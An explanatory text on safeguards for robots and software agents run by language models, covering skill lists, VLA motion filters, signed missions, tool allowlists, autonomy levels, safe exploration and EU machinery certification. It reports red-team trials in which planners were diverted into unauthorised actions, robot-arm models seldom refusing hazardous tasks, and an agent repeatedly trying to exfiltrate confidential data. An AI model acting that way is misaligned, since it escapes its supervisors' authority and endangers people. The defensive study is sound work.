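The software has to check that the fallback is safe before the robot needs it, as RAIL does for collisions. If the arm could not stop safely while holding a 15 kg box above somebody's head, the shield should block the movement that would take the box there.

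## Restricting robots and software agents directed by language models

The warehouse supervisor may prefer to tell the robot in ordinary words which box to fetch. Engineers can use a language model as a *planner*, which turns the request into a series of skills from a fixed list, or a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns the request and the camera image directly into motions. The list limits what a planner can propose, but a VLA has no list, so engineers have to filter its motions while the robot runs. Either kind of model may also act on instructions that did not come from the supervisor, so engineers may want to check that an action is authorised as well as safe.

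### Choosing from a list of skills

An influential early planner was SayCan, which Google researchers presented in 2022. Its robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". At each step, a language model estimated how likely each description was to be the next step in fulfilling the request. Separately trained networks estimated the robot's chance of completing each skill from its current state. The software multiplied the two estimates:

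score = usefulness × chance of success

The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, and the process repeated until the highest-scoring entry was "done".

Suppose the warehouse robot is at its charging station when the supervisor asks for the box on shelf 14. The scores might be:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the box | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
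| Drive to shelf 14 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Place the box on the packing table | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Stop | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

If the robot chose actions only by their usefulness, it would try to pick up a box that is out of reach. Because it also considers each action's chance of success, it drives to the shelf first.

Current planners often have more freedom. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes some that produce structured tool calls, some that write Python code, and some whose free text other software translates into robot commands. A program can repeat skills and calculate the coordinates it passes to them, so even a short list of allowed skills can permit a huge number of different commands.

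If the software accepts only listed skills with listed arguments, the model cannot command anything else, whatever text it produces. ROSClaw's checking layer worked this way and blocked every forbidden action that four language models proposed. But the list does not determine whether a permitted command suits the situation. Suppose a worker is reaching into shelf 14 when the robot arrives. "Pick up the box" may still have a 90% chance of success, because success means only that the robot ends up holding the box. Skills are also scored relative to each other, so the robot carries out the best-scoring one even if every option is dangerous.

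Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this has been a weak safeguard in robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on a benchmark in which three models controlled real robot arms and were given five deliberately hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were divided equally among models and tasks, that model refused that task every time. The number of refusals does not show how often the arms would have caused harm, because they may have failed at some of the tasks the models did not refuse.

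### Safety that depends on the situation

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots need layered, context-aware safeguards because people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions. George Pappas, the senior author, told Penn Today that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act on human values, had made substantial progress with chatbots.

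Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes chatbot safety as absolute, since a model should not give out a bomb recipe no matter who asks. The case for treating robots differently is that their movements are harder to sort into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In the article's example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, the same tilt of the arm could fill a cup or scald a hand. A fixed rule to always allow or always refuse pouring would make a kitchen robot either dangerous or of little use.

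The contrast between robots and chatbots is probably too sharp. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) note in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that the same reply can support one person and harm another. The difference may be that a robot's safety also depends on physical facts that the instruction leaves out, such as where somebody's hand is.

Fixed limits can still deal with some hazards that seem to depend on context. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care-home resident who asks a robot to run a bath, "nice and toasty". A cap on the water temperature would prevent scalding, however the robot interprets "toasty". But a cap of this kind cannot determine whether the robot may leave this particular resident alone in the bath.

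According to *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), classical robot safety often assumes limits that engineers can define in advance, while robots run by large models work in open-ended surroundings where the hazards depend on context. Some component therefore has to interpret the situation, and it is often itself a learned model, which can be wrong. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which safeguards can either cover many kinds of harm but enforce limits weakly, or enforce limits strongly but cover few kinds of harm.

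Engineers can limit the damage from a wrong interpretation by letting it remove actions but never add any. If C(s) is the set of actions that the interpreting component considers appropriate in state s, the robot may carry out only actions in

V(s) ∩ C(s).

A vision model can block the picking skill when it detects a worker reaching into shelf 14. If it misses the worker, the speed cap and the verified safe set still apply. If it detects a worker who is not there, the robot loses time. But if the model could also raise the speed cap whenever an aisle looked empty, one mistake could remove a protection that engineers had proved.

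### Filtering a VLA's motions

A VLA outputs movement commands rather than named skills that engineers could allow or forbid. For example, π0.5, which many researchers use, outputs small changes in the gripper's position and orientation, several at a time. Engineers can correct these commands with the methods for continuous actions described earlier. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) did this with ATACOM for an arm playing air hockey. FEARL instead gives a small verified network the final choice of action.

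Three recent filters leave π0.5 unchanged and use a condition based on barrier functions to find the permitted command closest to the one it proposes. They enclose objects and parts of the arm in ellipsoids and try to keep the ellipsoids apart. They differ mainly in which objects they avoid and how they locate them.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called AEGIS. Before the arm moves, a vision-language model examines the scene and names the most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton". An object detector finds it in the camera image, and depth measurements from two cameras give its shape. The software then fits one ellipsoid around the obstacle and uses another for the gripper.

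The researchers tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenes in which everyday objects stand near the target or in the arm's path. Over 1,600 runs, AEGIS reduced the share with a collision from 82.9% to 31.1%. It also raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over objects that then hid the target. In the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu's group notes that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, where the VLA may behave erratically.

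Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids completely enclose both. But the software discards the farthest 20% of the measured points to remove noise, so the obstacle's ellipsoid can be too small. They list this among the causes of the remaining collisions, along with choosing the wrong obstacle and hitting the obstacle with an unguarded part of the arm.

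AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, because the vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this delay by using the VLA's own *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to a calculation. They found a part of π0.5 whose attention reliably concentrates on the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, exempts that object and treats every other object as an obstacle, updating all their positions 20 times a second. KNOWS exempts nothing if no object stands out, and it stops the arm if it finds no safe command.

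Park's group compared KNOWS with a stand-in for designs like AEGIS, a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it. The results therefore do not measure AEGIS itself. Averaged over four groups of tasks with moving obstacles, the arm collided in 76% of runs without a filter, 71% with the stand-in and 27% with KNOWS. The stand-in did better with stationary obstacles, where the arm collided in 21% of runs, compared with 27% with KNOWS.

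The exemption makes the filter depend on the policy it is meant to correct. If the VLA reaches for the wrong object, its attention will probably mark that object as the target, and KNOWS will stop protecting it. The attention signal also tends to be weaker when the VLA is about to fail. In 80 runs, a measure of early attention to the correct object ranked a successful run above a failed one 89% of the time.

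AEGIS and KNOWS guard only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock over a glass that the gripper avoids. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter also tracks the obstacle by *optical flow*, which measures how small patches of the image move. It updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second, but not its shape, orientation or height.

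| Filter | Objects it avoids | Guarded parts of the arm | Perception it depends on | Runs with a collision, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | One named obstacle, assumed to stay still | Gripper | Choice of obstacle by a vision-language model; one set of depth measurements | 82.9% and 31.1%, stationary obstacles |
| KNOWS | Everything except the target | Gripper | Object outlines and depth at every step; the VLA's attention | 76.3% and 26.9%, moving obstacles |
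| Agarwal and Raghunathan | One named obstacle, which may move | Gripper, wrist and forearm | Choice of obstacle by a vision-language model; one set of depth measurements; optical flow | 65.6% and 27.3%, average of five kinds of motion and one stationary case |

The tests used different obstacles, so the figures in the last column are not comparable across filters. However, Agarwal and Raghunathan also ran AEGIS in their own six conditions, where the robot collided in 35.7% of runs with AEGIS and 27.3% with their filter. They counted a run as a collision if the obstacle moved more than 1 mm, even if the robot had not touched it directly. If only recorded contact between robot and obstacle counts, their filter lowered the rate from 53.9% to 13.2%.

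These experiments also test Hu and colleagues' explanation that the remaining collisions come mainly from errors in perception, not from the control method. Agarwal and Raghunathan tested a filter that protects only the gripper. It had collisions in 31.3% of runs when it relied on cameras and in 21.9% when it was given the exact shape and position of stationary obstacles. Protecting the wrist and forearm as well lowered the figure with exact information to 14.4%. Better perception would therefore help, but many collisions have other causes.

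One possible cause is that the elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids. Another is that the software carries out the VLA's original command when the solver finds no command that satisfies all the constraints, which is the opposite of refusing by default. The researchers identify safe fallback behaviour as future work, and it would be essential before anyone used the filter near people.

In a small test on a real robot arm, Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter reduced contact with the obstacle from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16. If the filter made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The true contact rate with the filter could still be as high as 42%, at 95% confidence. The arm completed its task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without.

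None of these filters could replace the protective distance around a person. The simulated obstacles in Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests moved at 0.05 m/s, while a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.4 m between two position updates. The filters also address only contact with objects that the task does not involve, so they would not prevent the arm from crushing the object it was told to pick up.

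### Fixing the permitted actions in a signed mission

A safe action may not be the one requested. Suppose a supervisor sends a robot to packing table 2, but its language-model planner reads an old notice that table 2 is closed and chooses table 3. The route is clear and the speed is within limits, so every safety check passes and the box goes to the wrong customer. An attacker who can influence what the model reads, sees or hears may be able to cause such a change deliberately.

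AuthGuard-R, a system proposed by Chepuri and Srivastava, prevents this by fixing the permitted actions before the planner starts. Software first converts the supervisor's request into a structured *mission*. For this delivery, the mission might name the robot, the box, shelf 14, table 2, a top speed of 1 m/s and a deadline of 14:30. After the supervisor confirms the mission, the software adds a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if anyone alters the mission.

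While the robot runs, a checking program called a gate compares each proposed action with the signed mission M. If Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that the mission permits in state s at time t, and a separate gate checks safety, the robot may carry out an action a only if

a ∈ Π_M(s, t) ∩ V(s).

Chepuri and Srivastava argue that the planner cannot enlarge its own authority, a property they call *non-escalation*. The gate derives the set of permitted actions only from a mission whose signature it has verified. The planner's text reaches the gate only as a proposed action, which the gate accepts only if it belongs to that set. The planner cannot change the mission because it has no key to sign a new one. Every accepted action is therefore permitted by the mission the supervisor signed, even if an attacker controls everything the planner writes. If table 2 really is closed, the supervisor has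 to sign a new mission.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The signing key is secret, and nobody has tampered with the gate, its clock or its records.
- The gate checks correctly whether an action belongs to the permitted set.
- The description of each action matches what the robot will physically do.
- The robot's information about its own state is correct. If it is at table 3 but its software places it at table 2, the gate will approve putting the box down there.
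- The mission says what the supervisor meant.

The last assumption failed in an early test. Chepuri and Srivastava meant to let a robot return to base only when its battery was low, but left that condition out of the mission. The gate accepted an unwanted return because the mission permitted it. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

The researchers then tried to divert two language models from their missions in 240 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 18% to 20% of its trials, depending on the type of attack, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 60% to 83%. The gate rejected all 109 of these proposals. Many of them broke the mission in similar ways, so the result mainly confirms that the software applies its rule correctly. In a separate test of 11 unauthorised but physically harmless actions, a safety gate alone accepted all 11, while the two gates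 together accepted none.

There is much less evidence about how often the gate would block legitimate work. It accepted all seven authorised actions in the tests, but with so few trials, the false rejection rate could be as high as 35% at 95% confidence. The experiments used symbolic descriptions of actions, without a robot or a physical simulator.

A strict mission could block the robot's fallback action. Suppose the deadline passes while the arm is holding a 15 kg box, or the base has to move away from a fire exit through an aisle outside the mission. The fallback would pass the safety gate but fail the authorisation gate. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore propose authorising a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force and returning to a marked safe position. For the warehouse robot, this set would also have to include putting down whatever it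 is holding.

### Software agents

A software agent acts through *tool calls*, such as reading a file or making a payment. If a program checks every call against a list of permitted tools and arguments, often called an *allowlist*, before the call runs, it can guarantee that the agent never uses an unlisted tool or a forbidden value. But checking each call separately can't enforce a limit on the total, since three permitted payments of 200 exceed a daily limit of 500. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a running total and uses a logic solver to check whether each call would break a rule. The rules then hold after any number of calls, by the same induction as for a robot's verified safe actions. The agent needs no fallback action because a refused payment leaves the account unchanged. In tests with five language models, the solver blocked every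 attempt to split a payment or raise the limit and accepted all the legitimate sequences.

These guarantees cover only what the rules describe. A payment of 200 to the wrong supplier is within the daily limit, so the solver accepts it unless another rule lists the permitted suppliers. An allowlist also restricts little when its tools accept almost any argument. If its only entry is "run a program", it may permit nearly everything the computer can do, and an email tool with a fixed list of recipients can still send them confidential text. Wu and colleagues handled a similar problem by recording that an agent had read confidential data and then blocking its access to the public internet. This stopped an agent that spent 12 rounds trying to get the data out. They acknowledge that their method suits rights that people can list in advance better than it suits open-ended tasks. Engineers can't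 easily write a rule that recognises every confidential sentence, so they may have to withhold the email tool from any agent that has opened a confidential file.

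## Adding actions after deployment

A robot's restrictions, whether a list of skills, a signed mission or a calculated safe set, reflect what engineers knew when they approved them. Suppose a supplier later switches from cardboard cartons to plastic crates for 40 of the 300 deliveries in a shift. If the robot is approved to pick only closed cartons, it leaves the crates on the shelf and misses 13% of its deliveries, even if its gripper could hold the crates.

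Someone has to add new actions to the whitelist, and each addition can introduce errors. If an action is missing, the robot usually fails to make a delivery, but if someone wrongly approves an action, the enforcing software will run it every time the policy selects it. A new skill also has to be safe before and after every existing one, so adding a 21st skill to a list of 20 creates 41 new ordered pairs, including the new skill followed by itself. TurnTrout suggested letting the agent propose additions, but a person would still have to judge them.

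### Levels of autonomy

An approval can also specify how closely a person must supervise the action. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, use four levels:

- Level 0: a person performs the action or controls the robot directly.
- Level 1: the robot asks for approval before it acts.
- Level 2: the robot acts while a person watches and can take over.
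- Level 3: the robot acts alone.

An *autonomy profile* κ(s, a) gives the set of permitted levels for each state s and action a. The software chooses an action and a level l together, and may use them only if

l ∈ κ(s, a).

Among the permitted levels, it looks for the one with the lowest expected cost, which includes the person's time. Suppose the warehouse robot has to cross a forklift lane. Asking for approval takes 20 seconds of the supervisor's time. Watching the crossing takes 10 seconds, plus another 60 if the supervisor has to take over. If the probability of taking over is p, watching takes 10 + 60p seconds on average, which is less than asking takes when p is below one in six.

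Basich and colleagues define the system's competence as the level of autonomy that would be optimal if the software knew exactly how its human supervisor responds. This differs from a tested failure rate because it depends on the supervisor's opinion of the robot as well as on the robot's abilities.

The software has to learn p from experience, so it must sometimes try a level it has not used. Under *gated exploration*, a person must first give it permission to add that level to κ. It considers only neighbouring levels and tries those with lower expected costs more often.

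The researchers prove that the software eventually settles on the cheapest level for every state and action. The proof requires that:

- the person nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, and the pattern of answers doesn't change over time;
- the robot keeps encountering every combination of state and action, and its estimates of the person's responses converge;
- the person is willing to permit each level on some path from the starting level to the cheapest one.

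They tested the system on a simulated campus delivery robot that had to pass through doors and over crossings. At first, it could pass these obstacles only at levels 0 and 1. On a fixed route, the share of actions at each level changed as follows:

| Level | At the start | After 25 deliveries | After 100 deliveries | After 150 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a person acts) | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
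| 1 (the robot asks first) | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 (a person watches) | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 (the robot acts alone) | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By delivery 150, after about 275 responses from the person, the robot used the lowest-cost level in almost all the states it could still reach. With random routes, it took about 450 deliveries and 375 responses to reach the same point across the whole campus.

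A simulated self-driving car also learned to pass an obstacle by entering the oncoming lane. It had to ask before doing so, but once in the lane it needed a supervisor who could take over, because stopping to wait for an answer was no longer safe. The car reached the most efficient level in almost 90% of states with fewer than 60 responses.

These experiments measured how well the software matched the most efficient level, so they are evidence that the supervisor has less work, not that the robot has fewer accidents. The theorem doesn't guarantee fewer accidents either. A supervisor who approves everything is perfectly consistent and so satisfies the first condition. The software would then learn to act alone even where the robot is dangerous.

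A robot that acts alone also stops receiving the feedback that could show it needs supervision again. The car ended up passing the obstacle entirely at level 3, where it received no more feedback. If its brakes had then worn out, the software would have had no overrides to learn from.

### Conditions that the software does not record

A careful supervisor can also seem inconsistent. Suppose the supervisor lets the warehouse robot lift sealed cartons but not open ones, and the software records both as "box". The recorded approvals and refusals will show no pattern, and the robot may keep requesting approval for every box.

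A follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), describes software that looks for situations in which it can't predict the person's response with enough confidence. It then searches the robot's other sensor data for a feature that explains why the responses vary. In one example, the person approves opening doors half the time. After the robot adds door size to its model, it finds that the person always approves opening light doors and never approves opening heavy ones. In simulated deliveries, a robot that could add features had lower operating costs than one that could not.

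The warehouse engineers could use the same signal when they review the list. A skill that is approved only some of the time may need another condition, such as "carton sealed", before they consider raising its level.

### Expanding a safe area from measurements

Software can also propose additions by reasoning from what the robot has already measured. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, start from a small set of states known to be safe and assume that safety changes gradually from one state to the next. Their *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that estimates a safety measure at each state, together with a standard deviation that is larger where there are fewer measurements nearby. A new state s′ counts as safe if some trusted state s satisfies

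(mean at s − β × standard deviation at s) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

Here h is the lowest acceptable value of the safety measure, β sets how cautious the estimate is, and L is the assumed maximum rate at which the safety measure changes with distance.

Suppose the warehouse opens a new loading area, where the robot may drive at 1 m/s only if it can brake at 1 m/s² or more. At the entrance, the model estimates a braking rate of 2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1. With β = 2, the cautious estimate is 1.8 m/s². If the engineers assume that braking changes by at most 0.25 m/s² per metre, the robot may drive at 1 m/s anywhere within (1.8 − 1)/0.25 = 3.2 m of the entrance. If it drives 3.2 m and obtains the same estimate there, it may continue up to 6.4 m from the entrance.

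Now suppose rain has blown in through the dock door. From 5 m onwards, braking falls by 1.2 m/s² per metre, so it is only 0.8 m/s² at 6 m. The rule approved that spot because its lower bound on braking there was 1.8 − 0.25 × 2.8 = 1.1 m/s². The robot needs 0.625 m to stop there, but the approval allows only 0.5 m.

If the engineers had set L to 1.2, the robot would have advanced in steps of about 0.67 m at first and stopped about 5.7 m from the entrance, where it could still brake at 1.2 m/s². That would have taken nine moves but kept the robot off the slippery floor.

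A safe state can be a trap, such as the bottom of a ramp that the robot can descend but not climb. Turchetta and colleagues therefore also require a safe route to each new state and a safe route back. They tested this with a simulated rover on a terrain model of a 120 by 70 m area of Mars. In 525 iterations, the rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. Without the check for a return route, it soon got stuck. When it ignored the slope limit, it drove into a crater and eventually attempted a slope that was too steep.

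*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar idea to a robot whose movements the engineers can predict only roughly. The method uses a Lyapunov function, whose value must fall at every step even under the model's worst plausible prediction. The robot starts with a policy that works in a small region, and takes measurements where the model is least certain but still predicts that the robot can recover. These measurements make the predictions more precise, which lets the software approve a larger region. In simulation, a pendulum controller started with a model that had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the controller's safe region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell.

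### How reliable the expansion guarantees are

Both groups prove that their methods stay safe with high probability, but their experiments used less cautious settings than the proofs require. They fixed β at 2, which is meant to make each individual decision safe with high probability, rather than the whole run.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) tested this shortcut in SafeOpt, a related method that tunes a robot's settings by trying only those it considers safe. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs (29%) on one artificial function. It had a correct value for L, so a wrong L did not cause these failures. The 29% rate applies only to that function, but it shows that the shortcut can fail often even when the smoothness assumption is true.

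Restoring the theoretical value of β requires an upper limit on the unknown function's norm, a measure of how irregular the function is. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of guessing this limit wrongly for a function whose true norm was 5. SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when the assumed limit was 1, and when it was 25, SafeOpt explored so cautiously that it didn't find the best setting in the available trials.

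Their own method estimates the limit from data, and it set the limit too low only twice in a test on 200 artificial functions. It also tuned a real pendulum's controller over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. But the researchers acknowledge that its guarantee assumes the real function resembles the random functions used for the estimate. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type methods are safe in practice while they depend on such a limit.

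Fiedler and colleagues propose relying on L instead, because engineers can interpret it physically. They warn against estimating L during exploration, since the robot would have to make safe measurements before it knew which measurements were safe. For the loading area, an engineer could avoid this problem by pushing a test wheel across the wet and dry floor by hand.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that no policy can be certified as safe without assumptions about the unknown system's structure. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that improving the model and expanding the safe region are a single task, because each depends on the other.

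The expansion also cannot respond to a floor that gets worse. In the version Turchetta and colleagues analyse, once a state counts as safe, it always does. This is reasonable for rocks on Mars, but not for a loading area that is dry in the morning and wet in the afternoon.

### Estimating competence during a task

A robot may also be able to estimate its own chance of success and stop when that chance is low. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide this estimate, which they call *factorised machine self-confidence*, into five factors:

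- whether the expected outcome meets the required standard;
- how good the planning software's solution is;
- whether the robot's model and data are valid for the situation;
- whether the robot's objective matches what the user wants;
- how the robot has performed on similar tasks.

The researchers have developed calculations for the first two factors, and these behaved as intended in simulations of a delivery robot. The calculations still missing matter most when somebody wants to add an action. If the robot's model is wrong about crates, the software can find an excellent plan and predict success with high confidence, and neither of the first two factors will reveal the mistake.

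An estimate made before the task can also go out of date. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) update it when the robot observes something it had predicted to be unlikely. To measure how unlikely an observation is, they add up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the warehouse robot predicts a 70% chance of no pallets in an aisle, a 20% chance of one, 7% of two and 3% of three. If it sees two, the sum is 0.03, because only three pallets was less likely. This is below their threshold of 0.05, so the software simulates the rest of the task again from the current state.

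In the tests, a simulated robot chose among three delivery points in an area with craters and dust, with 100 attempts per condition. Reassessing during the trip made no difference when the obstacles stayed put. When the obstacles moved after ten steps, the robot made significantly more deliveries with reassessment than with a single estimate at the start. But apart from the moved obstacles, the robot's model exactly matched the simulated world, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the robot's model of its own movements is wrong.

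People can use these estimates too. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), online participants decided when to let a robot navigate by itself, and in some tasks the robot first reported its confidence. According to Conlon and colleagues, these reports improved the participants' decisions and their performance.

*Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes a robot that asks a person about its competence whenever its surroundings look unfamiliar. On recorded images from an office building, the software learned that it could find people in corridors but not in a cluttered laboratory, and it needed no help on a second pass. It generalises by visual similarity, which would be risky in the loading area, where a wet floor can look much like a dry one.

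### Deciding when to ask for help

A robot directed by a language model needs a rule for when an instruction is too ambiguous to act on. The model's own confidence is a poor guide, because it can be high for a wrong answer. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, correct for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples with known answers. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

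1. The model lists four possible next actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a confidence to each option.
3. The software keeps every option above the threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the warehouse engineers want the correct action to remain after step 3 at least 90% of the time. They collect 99 typical requests and record the model's confidence in the correct action for each. They then sort these confidences from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the threshold. If a new request comes from the same mix, the confidence in its correct action is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the list, so it has at least a 90% chance of reaching the threshold.

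With a threshold of 0.2, the robot asks which of two boxes on shelf 14 to take if the model's confidences in them are 0.55 and 0.35. If the confidences are 0.85 and 0.10, it takes the first box without asking. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are badly calibrated, although the robot may then ask more often.

In 50 trials with a real arm that sorted toy food, the arm completed 74% of its tasks, against a target of 75%. It asked for help in 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Without help, it completed only 38% of its tasks. In a kitchen, a mobile robot asked for help in 67% of trials. It chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks, because a correct plan can still fail when the robot carries it out.

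Ren and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes a correct description of the objects, actions that the robot can execute, and a person who answers faithfully. The new requests must also resemble the examples. When the warehouse starts handling crates, the engineers would need to collect new examples, since the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold.

### When the robot is confidently wrong

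None of these methods makes the robot ask for help every time it is wrong. Conformal prediction limits the average error over all requests, so one type of request can always go wrong while the average stays within the limit. Suppose 5% of requests involve two similar cartons, one of them full of glass, and the model always chooses the wrong one with high confidence. The robot would never ask about these requests, yet it could still meet a 90% target.

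Protection against such errors cannot depend on the robot's confidence. The speed cap, force limits and shield apply however confident the planner is, but they won't detect that the robot has picked up the wrong carton. To find those errors, someone has to check a random sample of the deliveries the robot made without asking.

Such checks are slow to find rare errors. If the robot is confidently wrong in 1% of deliveries and a supervisor checks 15 random deliveries per shift, the supervisor will find an error about once in seven shifts, by which time the robot will have made about 20 errors.

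### Reviewers who approve by habit

At the rate seen in the kitchen experiment, the warehouse robot would ask for help about 200 times in a shift of 300 deliveries. A supervisor who answers that many questions, nearly all of them harmless, may stop reading them. The experiments described here do not measure this risk. Basich and colleagues left tests with people to future work, and Ren and colleagues assumed that people would answer faithfully.

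Suppose the supervisor should refuse four of the 200 requests, but approves 90% of all requests without looking and judges the rest correctly. On average, the supervisor will catch only 0.4 of the four. The approval rate will be 99.8% instead of the correct 98%, so careless review will make the robot look more competent. Software that learns from approvals could then request less supervision.

The engineers can measure the supervisor's attention by occasionally inserting a clearly unsafe request that the robot will not carry out even if the supervisor approves it. If the supervisor refuses all 30 such requests, the true miss rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. Asking fewer questions would probably also help the supervisor stay attentive. If the robot asks the same harmless question 50 times a day, the engineers should test that action and decide whether to allow it without asking.

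### A procedure for the warehouse robot

For the plastic crates, the engineers could proceed as follows:

1. **Log the refusals.** The software records each refused action, the rule that blocked it, the sensor data and the time lost. The log shows 40 refused crates per shift.
2. **Review the cause.** An engineer checks whether the robot was right to refuse, whether the checking software was too cautious, or whether the list lacks an entry. The engineer also identifies the worst plausible harm, which here is a 15 kg crate falling on somebody.
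3. **Test the new skill.** The team uses a random sample of crates and the same trial counts as for any other skill with that level of harm. The tests include driving with a crate and putting it down.
4. **Approve it for stated conditions.** The entry might permit dry, closed crates of up to 12 kg on shelves up to 1.4 m high, with one version of the software and gripper. It also has an expiry date.
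5. **Reduce supervision in stages.** The robot first asks before each pick, then works under observation, and finally works alone. Each change requires evidence from outcomes, since the approval rate may only reflect the supervisor's habits.
6. **Withdraw the approval after failures.** The engineers set the limits before the skill goes into use, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep the crates moving.

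A serious event, such as a crate falling near a person, should suspend the skill at once on every robot with the same software and gripper. One minor failure is too little evidence to justify suspension. Suppose the engineers accept that a robot will leave a crate on the shelf in 5% of attempts, and they suspend the skill if it fails ten or more times in a block of 100. A skill that fails 5% of the time would be suspended in about 3% of blocks. If its failure rate rose to 15%, it would be suspended in about 94% of them.

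A suspension should block new picks immediately, but a robot already holding a crate should still have a tested way to lower it to the floor.

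## Getting the robot certified under standards and law

The warehouse's own rules for approving and suspending skills do not make the robot legal to use. In the European Union, nobody may put an industrial robot to work until its manufacturer has declared that it meets the safety requirements for machinery. People then call the robot "certified", although usually no outside body has examined it.

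### Who vouches for what

The main European law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the risks, runs the tests, puts the evidence in a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. By signing, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the machine's compliance.

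For some products, the manufacturer must also involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess such products. This body can examine the design and a specimen, then issue a *type-examination certificate* valid for at most five years.

Perhaps neither document covers the robot as installed. An arm without a gripper or a task usually counts as "partly completed machinery", which nobody may put into service until the finished machine has its own declaration. The integrator who combines the arm with a base, a gripper and a scanner therefore takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole machine. The integrator's risk assessment has to cover the intended use, foreseeable misuse and the way the parts affect one another. When assessing the warehouse robot, the integrator should notice that the arm was approved on the assumption that its base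 would be stationary.

A certificate normally covers a type of machine and its safety functions, and gives little evidence of how well the robot performs each learned skill. A robot that missed every box could still comply if its misses endangered nobody. The Regulation does require precautions against falling objects, but the manufacturer could meet that requirement by keeping people away from raised boxes, without showing that the picking skill drops fewer than one box in a thousand.

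### When a learned safety function needs outside assessment

The Regulation defines a *safety function* as a function that serves to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Stopping for a person is a safety function, but choosing where to grip a box usually is not. Outside assessment is compulsory for safety functions that rely on systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This applies both to safety components sold separately and to systems built into a machine. If the system is built in, the notified body assesses only that part of the robot.

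If the warehouse robot has a learned picking policy but an ordinary laser scanner and speed limiter protect people, the policy performs no safety function, so it does not trigger outside assessment. If the robot instead stops when a neural network detects people in camera images, and that network keeps learning in the warehouse, the manufacturer must get an assessment from a notified body.

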